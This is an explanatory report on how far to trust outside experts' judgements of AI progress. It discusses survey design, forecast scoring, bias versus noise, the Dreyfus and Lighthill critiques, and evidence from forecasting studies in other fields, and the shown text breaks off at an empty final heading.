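# How much weight to give outside specialists' judgements of AI progress

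## Who counts as an outside expert, and what they are asked

An outside expert on artificial intelligence (AI) is someone with real standing in one field who comments on progress in another. The expert might be an economist, a biologist, or a computer scientist who works in a different part of AI. Such people matter because most of those in governments, firms and newsrooms who need a view of AI progress cannot get one directly from the research, so they rely on someone else's. The value of an expert's view depends on how much of the work the expert can see and, though people notice this less, on exactly what the expert was asked.

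Suppose a neuroscientist says that the machine-learning researchers she knows do not expect AI to learn new skills from as few examples as a person needs, at least not within ten years. (Machine learning, the approach behind nearly all current AI, means fitting a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand.) Her remark has two separate problems, though it sounds like a single, fairly good piece of evidence.

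One problem is that she studies brains and does not build AI systems, though she may use them daily and read about them with more understanding than most people. The other is that she is passing on the opinion of some researchers, and a listener doesn't know how many there were, whether she asked them or overheard them, or whether anyone actually said "ten years". Fixing one problem would not fix the other. An engineer at a leading AI company could misreport what her colleagues think, and an exact transcript of what the neuroscientist's friends said would not help much if they turned out to work on something other than AI.

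In this report, an *insider* is a researcher who works on the kind of system whose progress is in question. An *adjacent specialist* is an expert in a nearby field or subfield who follows that work but does not do it. A *second-hand report* is one person's account of what another person or group believes. An *impression* is a judgement given without a worked model or explicit calculation.

Insiders also rely mostly on impressions, so the word is not a dismissal of outsiders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 and classes their forecasts as based on judgement rather than an explicit model. Only 7.6% of respondents indicated that they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. A companion question asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of such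 machines. Its scale, printed in the *FAQ* (2025) of AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, goes from "I can't remember thinking about this" to "This has been a particular interest of mine", which 10.3% chose. Asking the neuroscientist's friends where they fall on that scale seems at least as useful as asking where they work. An adjacent specialist's judgement can also rest on an explicit model rather than an impression, as when an economist has built a growth model that includes AI.

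### Inside which work?

Whether someone counts as an insider depends on the question, and the label "AI researcher" only partly settles it. Grace and colleagues drew their respondents from people who had published in the previous year at six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts reasonably argues that a list of venues is more transparent than a survey team's own opinion of who is an expert. But an author can qualify with a paper on game theory just as with one on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. An author who has never trained an LLM is an adjacent specialist in work on frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

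The term "AI researcher" can cover people in very different fields. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers, listed AI safety and benchmarking among the areas of expertise respondents could tick, but also chip design, climate modelling and computational physics. A climate modeller who uses neural networks knows things about them that a neuroscientist probably doesn't, but may be no better at predicting what next year's LLM will do.

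Many AI researchers also see their own views as different from the typical researcher's. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, preprint) asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines will outdo people at every task. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. A neuroscientist who knows four or five AI researchers therefore can't easily tell whether their views are typical. Many respondents were also fairly new to their subject, with a median of five years in their area of AI.

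A mathematician is an insider on some questions about AI and an outsider on others. She can judge whether an AI system's proof is correct and whether it is any good, while the people who trained the system may be unable to follow it. But she is a well-informed outsider on whether the next system will prove harder theorems. She gives both answers in the same tone and with the same academic title.

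Even a professor who trains language models is an outsider on some questions, such as how much AI already speeds up AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a few companies hold the best evidence on this question, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. They add that most of the evidence that becomes public consists of reports by the companies' own researchers, who have reasons to play up AI's contribution. (LLMs drafted most of the review's text, and the human team checked it.)

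Some questions have hardly any insiders. Few researchers specialise in digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own, so *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) drew on 67 people with a range of backgrounds: 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. The future of AI as a whole once had few specialists too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 107 of the 170 respondents who named a home discipline came from computer science, 20 from philosophy, 14 from psychology or cognitive science and 3 from biology or neuroscience. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average and their expertise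 on the questions they had just answered at 5.85.

Today's panels deliberately mix different kinds of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes LEAP, a monthly panel that combines AI scientists with economists, policy researchers and high-performing forecasters. Other surveys leave out AI researchers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on national security about what AI can do. A headline that begins "experts think" could refer to any of these groups.

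### Three kinds of question

When people ask experts about "AI progress", they treat at least three questions as one: what systems can do now, how fast they are improving, and when they will reach some milestone. An expert can be good at answering one and poor at the others, because each requires different knowledge.

Finding out what AI systems can do now is a matter of testing them. It helps to know the task well enough to tell a right answer from a plausible one, which systems are current, and how the tests can mislead. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which developers score AI systems, can mislead in many ways. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could correctly guess a missing answer option 57% of the time on MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, which raises the suspicion that the exam was in its training data. A specialist in an adjacent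 field who tests systems on new problems from her own laboratory may well judge their current abilities more accurately than an insider who reads a leaderboard.

Judging how fast AI systems are improving requires testing successive generations with the same measure. Someone who tried a chatbot once and came away unimpressed can't judge the rate of improvement from that one experience. A test can also stop registering improvement as scores approach its ceiling. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since then, Sarma and colleagues note, many frontier models have scored in the high 80s, just below the roughly 90% scored by human experts. Anyone who looks only at the recent scores sees a plateau, which may reflect the limits of the test rather than a slowdown in AI progress.

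The choice of years also affects the estimated rate of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues quote a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It isn't obvious which figure to extrapolate from, and experience training LLMs doesn't settle the question by itself. But an outsider who last looked in 2025 may not know there is a choice.

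Predicting when a milestone will come is even harder, because it requires knowing the present level and the trend, and having a view of what could change that trend, including money, chips, data and regulation. It also requires defining the milestone. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would beat people at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The two questions sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance about seventy years apart.

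Some specialists disagree because they are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on the economy and society. Computer scientists typically forecast the first of these and economists the last. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Averaging their dates would not produce a useful forecast of either event.

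Predicting when AI will reach a milestone also takes forecasting skill, which is partly separate from expertise in AI. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Superforecasters, chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics, are experts in forecasting rather than AI research. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise when forecasting AGI.

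The neuroscientist's remark concerns a milestone, but her training bears mostly on the present. She could say a good deal about how many examples a person or a monkey needs to learn a skill, and could compare that with an existing AI system. Readers could easily trust the ten-year figure because of this expertise, but for that figure she is relying on her friends.

### Scoring a probability

A phrase like "they don't expect it" can't be checked, because it fits both a researcher who puts the chance at 45% and one who puts it at 2%. A probability forecast instead gives a number for an event that will clearly have happened or not by a stated date. "Learns new skills from as few examples as a person" is too vague to forecast this way until someone specifies which skills, which people, and who decides whether it has happened.

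The Brier score is a common way to grade such a forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A forecaster who says 80% should miss one time in five, so a single miss doesn't show that she forecasts badly. Over many forecasts, the important thing is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If four-fifths of her 80% events happen, her average score on them is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If only 60% happen, the average rises to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time, even though she was right that the events were more likely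 than not. Had she said 60%, she would have averaged 0.24. When events happen with frequency *q* and the forecaster gives each of them probability *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows whether she overstates or understates the probability.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose ten of twenty events happen. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who gives ten events a 90% chance, nine of which happen, and the other ten a 10% chance, one of which happens, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09. The second forecaster scores better because they had some idea which events would happen.

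A reported percentage also has to match the question the experts answered. In November 2025, a commenter under *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* discussed a figure of 23% that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched that scenario. A panelist could be nearly certain that about a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and still give the scenario itself a 5% chance. After the criticism, the Institute reworded its report to match the question.

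Scoring works best with many forecasts that resolve soon, and the neuroscientist's friends haven't given forecasts of that kind. If they had said 10%, they would wait up to ten years for a single score, 0.81 if the capability arrives and 0.01 if it doesn't, and a single score is almost no evidence of calibration. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true. A listener can look up how the same people did on nearer-term questions, such as whether a system would pass 90% on MMLU by 2025, but Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term, sharply defined questions and badly calibrated on long-term, vague ones.

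## How distance from the research changes a judgement

Specialists further from the research know less about it, which makes their judgements worse in one respect. Distance also changes how sure they are, what they would like to be true and how old their information is, and some of these changes can improve their judgements. A specialist in an adjacent field may do better than an insider on one question and much worse on another.

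### Talking about the work and doing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, and *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it competently with the people who do it. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, they equate interactional expertise with fluency in the specialists' language.

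Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent more than thirty years studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. An expert set seven questions about the subject, and Collins and a gravitational physicist each wrote answers. Nine researchers in the field then tried to pick out the physicist. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

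Nine judges is very few, but Collins later took a more elaborate test, with eight technical questions and more people for comparison. His marks compared well with the gravitational-wave physicists' and were much better than those of other physicists and other sociologists. The other physicists presumably knew far more physics than he did, so years among the specialists seem to have helped more on this topic than a degree in a neighbouring subject. He also marked the answers himself, and his marking was much closer to the specialists' than the other groups' was.

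Collins and his colleagues first played this "imitation game" with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges generally could not tell people well socialised in a group's language from full practitioners, but could identify those who were not.

It is hard to identify a contributory expert, someone who has done the research, by conversation alone, because a person can talk well about the work without having done it. Specialists in adjacent fields can acquire some expertise through conversation, but only if they put in the time. In an interview with Anecdote, Collins calls immersion in the specialists' talk the only way to keep up with the cutting edge. A neuroscientist who argues with machine-learning researchers every week may have acquired some of their expertise, while one who has read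 three popular books about AI probably has not.

Someone can pass the imitation game by giving the answers that specialists would give. But nobody in the field yet knows when a milestone will arrive, so passing doesn't show that someone can forecast it. An outsider who talks well about the research may also miss what researchers seldom write down, such as failed experiments.

### Who doubts the research least

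People who know less about a piece of research sometimes trust it more. Collins calls this "distance lends enchantment". A distant reader sees a tidy conclusion without the adjustments and arguments that the scientists who produced it remember.

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied missile guidance, proposed a more complicated pattern, the *certainty trough*. It is a curve of uncertainty against distance from the people who produce the knowledge. These producers have a fair amount of doubt. Doubt is lowest among people close to them, who are committed to the technology and rely on it but don't produce the evidence that it works. It is highest among people who are alienated from the technology or committed to a rival.

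If the same pattern holds for AI, specialists in adjacent fields could fall in very different places on the curve. A biologist who has rebuilt her laboratory's work around a language model may doubt the model less than its developers do, while a linguist who has spent his career on a rival theory of language may doubt it more than anyone. Both are outside experts, but an average of their views may reflect only their loyalties to the model and to the rival theory.

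The curve may not have this shape everywhere. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because people in many places contribute to a climate model.

This second difficulty applies to MacKenzie's horizontal axis, and it seems at least as serious for LLMs. One team collects the training data, another trains the model and another tests it, and members of the public then find failures that none of the teams expected. A researcher may know the training process in detail but rarely use the finished system for a whole day's work. MacKenzie and Lahsen both did close qualitative studies, which can't show how common either pattern is. But Lahsen's cases do show that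 insiders' lack of doubt is sometimes poorly informed and that heavy users can have well-informed complaints.

### Insiders with a stake

Evidence about bias is better in research funding than in AI, because in funding researchers can compare what close and distant experts say about the same work. The US National Institutes of Health fund medical research partly on the advice of committees of scientists. Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examines whether reviewers judge proposals in their own area more accurately than other proposals, or only more favourably.

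Close reviewers might favour an application because they like the topic or because they can see that it is good. To distinguish between these explanations, Li measured an application's quality by the later publications and citations connected with it, and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. She then compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, so if applicants with more of them did better than the quality of their applications explains, that suggests bias.

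In "Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation", Danielle Li found that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could judge the quality of applications close to their own work more accurately, but also favoured them. She concludes that the committees gained at least as much from this knowledge as they lost through the favouritism. A funder who replaced these reviewers with impartial outsiders might therefore choose worse projects.

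In a randomised experiment, researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, had 142 researchers score 15 proposals at a leading research university, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They argue that neither simple noise nor self-interest explains the pattern, and attribute it to limits on how people evaluate new ideas. Experts close to a proposal's topic may see more of what could go wrong.

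Differences between the two settings could explain the disagreement. NIH reviewers sit on a committee that helps decide which fields get money, so a reviewer may have a reason to champion her own. The evaluators in the experiment had less opportunity to do this. I would not expect either result to apply directly to forecasts of AI, because judging a proposal is a different task from predicting a field's progress. But together they are a reason not to assume that insiders are always biased towards optimism. An AI researcher might overrate the field as a whole but underrate a rival laboratory's method.

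Insiders may also share a bias because of who becomes an insider. In the American Economic Association's summary of the NIH study, Li points out that a student who looks at a "clubby" field from outside may decide not to enter it. Something similar could happen with beliefs. People who think a research programme is hopeless seldom spend ten years on it, so insiders will tend to have believed in it before they saw the evidence. A hundred insiders may therefore agree without having reached their view independently. An outsider is less likely to share that bias, though an economist or a biologist may bring errors common in her own field.

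### An old picture

Outsiders also tend to hear about results late. A year's delay hardly matters in most sciences, but it can in AI. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete half the time doubles every four months. This is between the doubling times of seven months and 89 days that METR's data give for different periods. Task length would then double three times in a year, so someone whose information is a year old would underestimate it by a factor of 8. The factor would be about 3 with a seven-month doubling time and about 17 with an 89-day one. The latest doubling time is the right one for this correction because it covers the months the person missed.

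Suppose that AI systems can now complete eight-hour tasks half the time, but an economist whose information is a year old believes the figure is one hour. She wants to know when it will reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. If the figure keeps doubling every four months, getting from 8 hours to 160 takes 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months. Because she starts from one hour, she counts 7.3 doublings and forecasts about 29 months, which is a year too late.

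If she also uses an old *rate*, and assumes a doubling every seven months, she will arrive at 51 months. For a distant milestone, an outdated rate can do more damage than an outdated impression of what systems can do today. (None of this means that the trend will continue. Someone with perfectly current information could still extrapolate it too far.)

Delay is also one of the easier problems to detect. A listener can ask the economist which system she last tried, when she tried it and where she got her growth rate. Insiders who work outside the leading companies have a milder version of the problem.

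### Bias and noise together

Whether an outsider's independence makes up for her ignorance depends on the sizes of two kinds of error. *Bias* is the error a judge makes in the same direction each time, and *noise* is the scatter around it. Suppose that each of a judge's errors consists of a constant bias *b* and a random deviation *d* that averages zero. The squared error is then *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Over many judgements the middle term averages zero, which leaves

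mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of *d*.

Suppose an insider and an outsider each predict the scores of many new systems on a benchmark. The insider guesses 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so her mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125. The outsider guesses only 4 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so hers is 4² + 10² = 116. The outsider does slightly better even though her guesses scatter twice as widely. If her standard deviation were 11, her mean squared error would be 137 and the insider would do better.

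I made these numbers up, and different ones could easily change the result. But the example shows why her knowing less doesn't settle whose judgement is better. Not knowing the details often adds noise. Being a year out of date adds bias when systems are improving, and a commitment to the technology or to its rival also adds bias. Averaging several independent judgements reduces the noise but leaves any bias that the judges share.

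### Dreyfus at RAND

In the 1960s RAND recruited a philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, to evaluate its new AI programme, and he wrote a scathing report. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began by comparing the field's promises with its results. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Dreyfus pointed out that the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A leading cyberneticist had praised a geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus looked up the proof and found it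 attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and programs still couldn't reliably choose the right word from context.

He then tried to explain the failures. He argued that people notice what matters on a chessboard without examining every piece, tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and leave a word's meaning vague until they need to settle it. A digital computer needs everything to be definite. But each word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a program would have to fix the meanings of all the others before it could fix any one of them.

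Dreyfus expected further progress in simple formal tasks such as checkers and some kinds of logic, and very little in chess or go. He called other tasks, including translating natural language and recognising varied, distorted patterns, totally intractable for digital computers. He thought these tasks would require an entirely different sort of machine, and that the difficulties at the time suggested "the boundary is near".

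Dreyfus's report did not persuade insiders, and Brey notes that Newell and Simon criticised it vigorously. The AI researcher Seymour Papert wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter discusses whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties and whether he had implied that his chess prediction was nearly fulfilled.

Dreyfus was clearly right that Simon's dates were too early. Simon's ten years ran out in 1967, and no computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. But Dreyfus was soon shown to be wrong about stagnation. He wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and seven years later another critic of the field rated the best programs at the level of experienced English club players. Digital computers can now translate languages, recognise distorted patterns and beat the best human players at chess and go.

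Hubert Dreyfus had correctly seen a weakness of one approach to AI. He and Stuart Dreyfus later described two early schools, one that relied on symbols and logic and another that simulated neurons and relied on statistics and learning. Today's LLMs descend mainly from the second school, and nobody has to write down every meaning for them in advance. Dreyfus's 1965 report quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on the possibility of a computer that works naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Dreyfus thought this would require a different kind of machine, but a different kind of program on a digital computer turned out to be able to do much of this.

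### Lighthill's two months

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and it asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, then wrote a survey that he described as a highly personal view of how AI appears to a lay person. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies.

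James Lighthill divided AI research into three parts. He saw definite promise in advanced automation and in computer models of the nervous system, although both had disappointed their founders. He was much harsher about the work in between, which he called "building robots", including general problem solving, language and game playing.

Lighthill thought the main obstacle was the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that has 30 options at each step must consider 810,000 sequences to look four steps ahead, and with more steps the number soon becomes too large for any computer. Programs avoided this only when people gave them a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject. He therefore expected the next 25 years to bring progress in specialised work and disappointment in general-purpose work, until the field split. He declined to speculate beyond the year 2000.

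Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, replied that the disputed middle part was basic research into the mechanisms of intelligence and needed no other justification. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were developing rules of thumb to cut down the search. Nobody could yet know how well these would work, so he thought Lighthill's pessimism about them was almost an act of faith. He also disputed Lighthill's claim that most people in the field were disappointed, and suggested that a visit to MIT would soon correct that impression.

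Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, objected to the categories in Lighthill's report. He read it as putting almost any experimental programming without an obvious application in the disreputable category, building robots. That would include computer chess but exclude a robot that packs parcels. Christopher Longuet-Higgins praised Lighthill's questions but agreed with Sutherland that general studies deserved a place. Roger Needham, a computer scientist, basically accepted Lighthill's conclusions.

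Sutherland and Needham both said that they were not experts in AI, and Needham added that the same was true of most of the contributors. Lighthill, whose report they were reviewing, was also an outsider. An overview that accompanies the Lighthill Report blames it for a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade.

Lighthill judged the timing of AI progress better than some of the enthusiasts did. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but neither happened. He was also largely right about twentieth-century programs, many of which did depend on knowledge that people had put in by hand.

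His more specific pessimistic predictions have held up poorly. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", yet by the mid-1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten amounts on cheques. He thought machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and he saw little future for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable. The specialisation he expected has partly reversed, since a single LLM can now translate, write programs and prove theorems.

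Both men were better at checking claims about the present than at predicting what computers would not do for decades, or ever. This is roughly what one would expect if distance reduces both shared bias and knowledge. Checking Simon's chess claims took patience and a willingness to offend him, but ruling out methods that nobody had developed yet took knowledge that the insiders also lacked. I don't put much weight on two cases, especially since people remember these for the quarrels they caused.

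### Whose question is it?

Critics could object that Dreyfus and Lighthill had no business judging AI. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls experts who judge matters outside their field "epistemic trespassers". A standard example is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who promoted vitamin C as a medicine. Ballantyne thinks that trespassing is everywhere in an age of interdisciplinary research, and that recognising this should make people more intellectually modest.

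The risk is greatest for listeners, because they usually can't tell where an expert's competence ends, and an expert who goes beyond it sounds no less confident. But the trespassing metaphor assumes that each question belongs to a field. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If the members of a field set its boundaries, they can dismiss any outside critic as a trespasser, including one who has caught them in a mistake.

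Some questions belong to several fields. Whether AI will lower wages depends on what AI systems will be able to do, what they will cost and how firms will use them. An AI researcher or an economist who answers the whole question therefore has to make judgements outside their own field. Dreyfus's question about how people understand words in context was one for philosophers and psychologists as well as programmers. Longuet-Higgins made a similar point in his reply to Lighthill, when he listed mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology among the sciences that AI could enrich.

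The standard Levy and Varley set in *Mind the guardrails* seems sensible to me. They agree that an outsider with relevant skills and evidence may have good reason to judge for herself, and they think this happens more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they say she must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking others' opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously.

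This would let the economist forecast wages without becoming an AI researcher. She would use her own expertise to estimate how quickly firms replace workers, and rely on someone else's forecast of what AI systems will do in 2030. She should say whose forecast she used and when they made it, so that readers can replace it with a newer one.

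## Evidence from other fields on specialists and near-specialists

An economist who relies on someone else's forecast of AI capabilities has to choose whose to use, and most people would choose whoever works closest to the subject. Researchers in other fields have tested whether such people judge best by putting the same questions to people at different distances from a subject and checking the answers. The closest people usually forecast little better than those slightly further away, and sometimes no better than a simple formula. On the cause of global warming, however, the closest people were the most likely to be right.

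### Political experts on and off their own ground

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts for about twenty years from 284 people who, according to the Journal of Accountancy, made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Jason Collins writes in *21 Expert Political judgment* that participants rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that GDP growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

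Tetlock's participants answered some questions inside their specialty and others outside it, where he called them "dilettantes". According to *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019), their 82,361 probability estimates were no better for specialty, years of experience or the access to classified information that some of them had. Of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible, 15% happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not. Being wrong that often about events called certain gives an average Brier score above 0.25, so the experts would have scored better on those events by saying 50%.

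Accounts of the book disagree about whether specialists merely matched the dilettantes. *How accurate are the experts on TV?*, a blog post that quotes another book's summary, reports that the experts did better *outside* their own area. According to notes by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, specialists overpredicted rare events by more than dilettantes did, which could explain such a result. They may have done so because someone who knows a country well can probably think of more ways for its government to fall.

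Knowledge of politics may still have helped. The same notes describe the returns on specific expertise as diminishing rapidly, which implies there were some, and Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, stresses that while the experts were bad, others were worse. Simple algorithms still beat the experts. Forecasters generally gave too much probability to change, so a rule that predicts more of the same starts with an advantage. It is less clear how to apply that rule to AI, where "more of the same" could mean that systems stay as they are or that they keep improving at the current rate.

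A later tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community, was a harder test of whether privileged information helps. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited forecasters without security clearances. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information by 25 or 30%. But the two sides combined their forecasters' opinions by different methods, so the gap doesn't measure how much the classified information helped.

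### Predicting an experiment

Perhaps little about political events can be known in advance. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to predict something more tractable, the results of an experiment in or near their own line of work. Nearly 10,000 people on an online marketplace for small jobs had pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of instructions. Some offered money for every 100 points, while others offered a donation to charity or a comparison with other people. The forecasters saw the average score in three versions and predicted it in the other 15.

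The 208 academics who completed the forecasts included behavioural economists, standard economists and psychologists. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores, so the scores were partly predictable. A typical individual missed by 169 points, or about 9% of the average score. But no conventional mark of expertise was associated with greater accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited academics were the most accurate. Neither a person's field nor experience with the online marketplace made a difference.

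The most careful comparison was between each academic's forecasts on topics she had published on and her forecasts on other topics. This removes differences in general ability between academics. Having published on a topic didn't help. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an improvement of 9 points, only about 5% of the average error.

Whether academics beat non-experts depended on how DellaVigna and Pope scored the forecasts. Workers from the online marketplace had average errors more than 50% larger than the academics' errors. But individual workers ranked the 15 versions about as well as individual academics did, and the workers' averaged forecasts ranked them better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, against 0.83 for the academics' average. Many workers generally guessed too low but still saw which incentives would work best. Their bias was much the same for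 every version, and a constant bias does not change a ranking.

If outsiders make the same kind of mistake about AI, a biologist's opinion about which laboratory tasks AI will take over first could deserve more weight than the dates she predicts for any of them.

DellaVigna and Pope are cautious about generalising. Their task was artificial, the forecasters spent only a few minutes on it, and experts might have a larger advantage where institutional detail matters, as in health insurance. The academics also came largely from behavioural economics conferences and similar lists, so even those who specialised in something else weren't far from the subject. DellaVigna and Pope had expected the most-cited researchers to do better and PhD students to do worse, and were wrong on both counts.

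### Reputation and accuracy

Scientists also seem to share a strong sense of who among them is the expert. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether that sense is accurate. They ran six workshops with 123 people from the life sciences, including medicine, ecology and the control of pests and diseases. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, everyone privately rated themselves and the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the workshop's topic. They then estimated between five and ten quantities, which the organisers could check against unpublished experiments, official databases and similar records.

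People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94. This held even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. But the ratings did little to predict who would be right. The correlation between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the group discussed the questions and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, where a negative number means that people with higher standing were closer to the truth. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

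Burgman and colleagues conclude that standing is a poor guide to performance, which seems right, but their data don't show that it is worthless. With 20 people in a workshop, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and five of the six correlations after discussion were at least slightly in favour of the people with higher standing. The average correlation, weighted by the number of participants, is about −0.18. Standing would then account for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the participants thought.

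### A year of social change

In two tournaments that began in 2020, social scientists could use both their theories and plenty of data to forecast societal change. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*).

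The 86 teams in the first tournament could choose among 12 measures of American society, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They received 39 months of past data for each measure and forecast each of the next 12 months. Six months later, 120 teams entered a second tournament, where they received newer data and forecast the next six months.

Grossmann and colleagues scored the forecasts by mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's average error by the error from guessing, in the past data, that each month would match the one before. A score of 1 means the two errors are equal, and lower is better. In the first tournament, the teams' average score was above 1 on nine of the 12 measures. That standard was rather harsh, since the past data came from before the pandemic and the forecasts covered its first year.

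A fairer test compared the teams with three simple methods forecasting the same year. One used the historical average, another used random steps of the usual size, and the third extended a straight line. The scientists significantly beat all three on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. Compared with the public, who had received the same data, they did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of bias about gender and careers, and no better on the other eight measures.

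Teams that had a member who had published on the topic, or that had experience of forecasting tournaments, made smaller errors, but each factor explained 1% or less of the variation in accuracy. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Their forecasting method seems to have mattered more. In the first tournament, forecasts that used past data were significantly better than the public's, but forecasts from the roughly half of teams that relied only on theory or intuition were not. So someone who hears a sociologist's forecast would do well to ask what data went into it, as well as what she has published.

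### When the specialists were right

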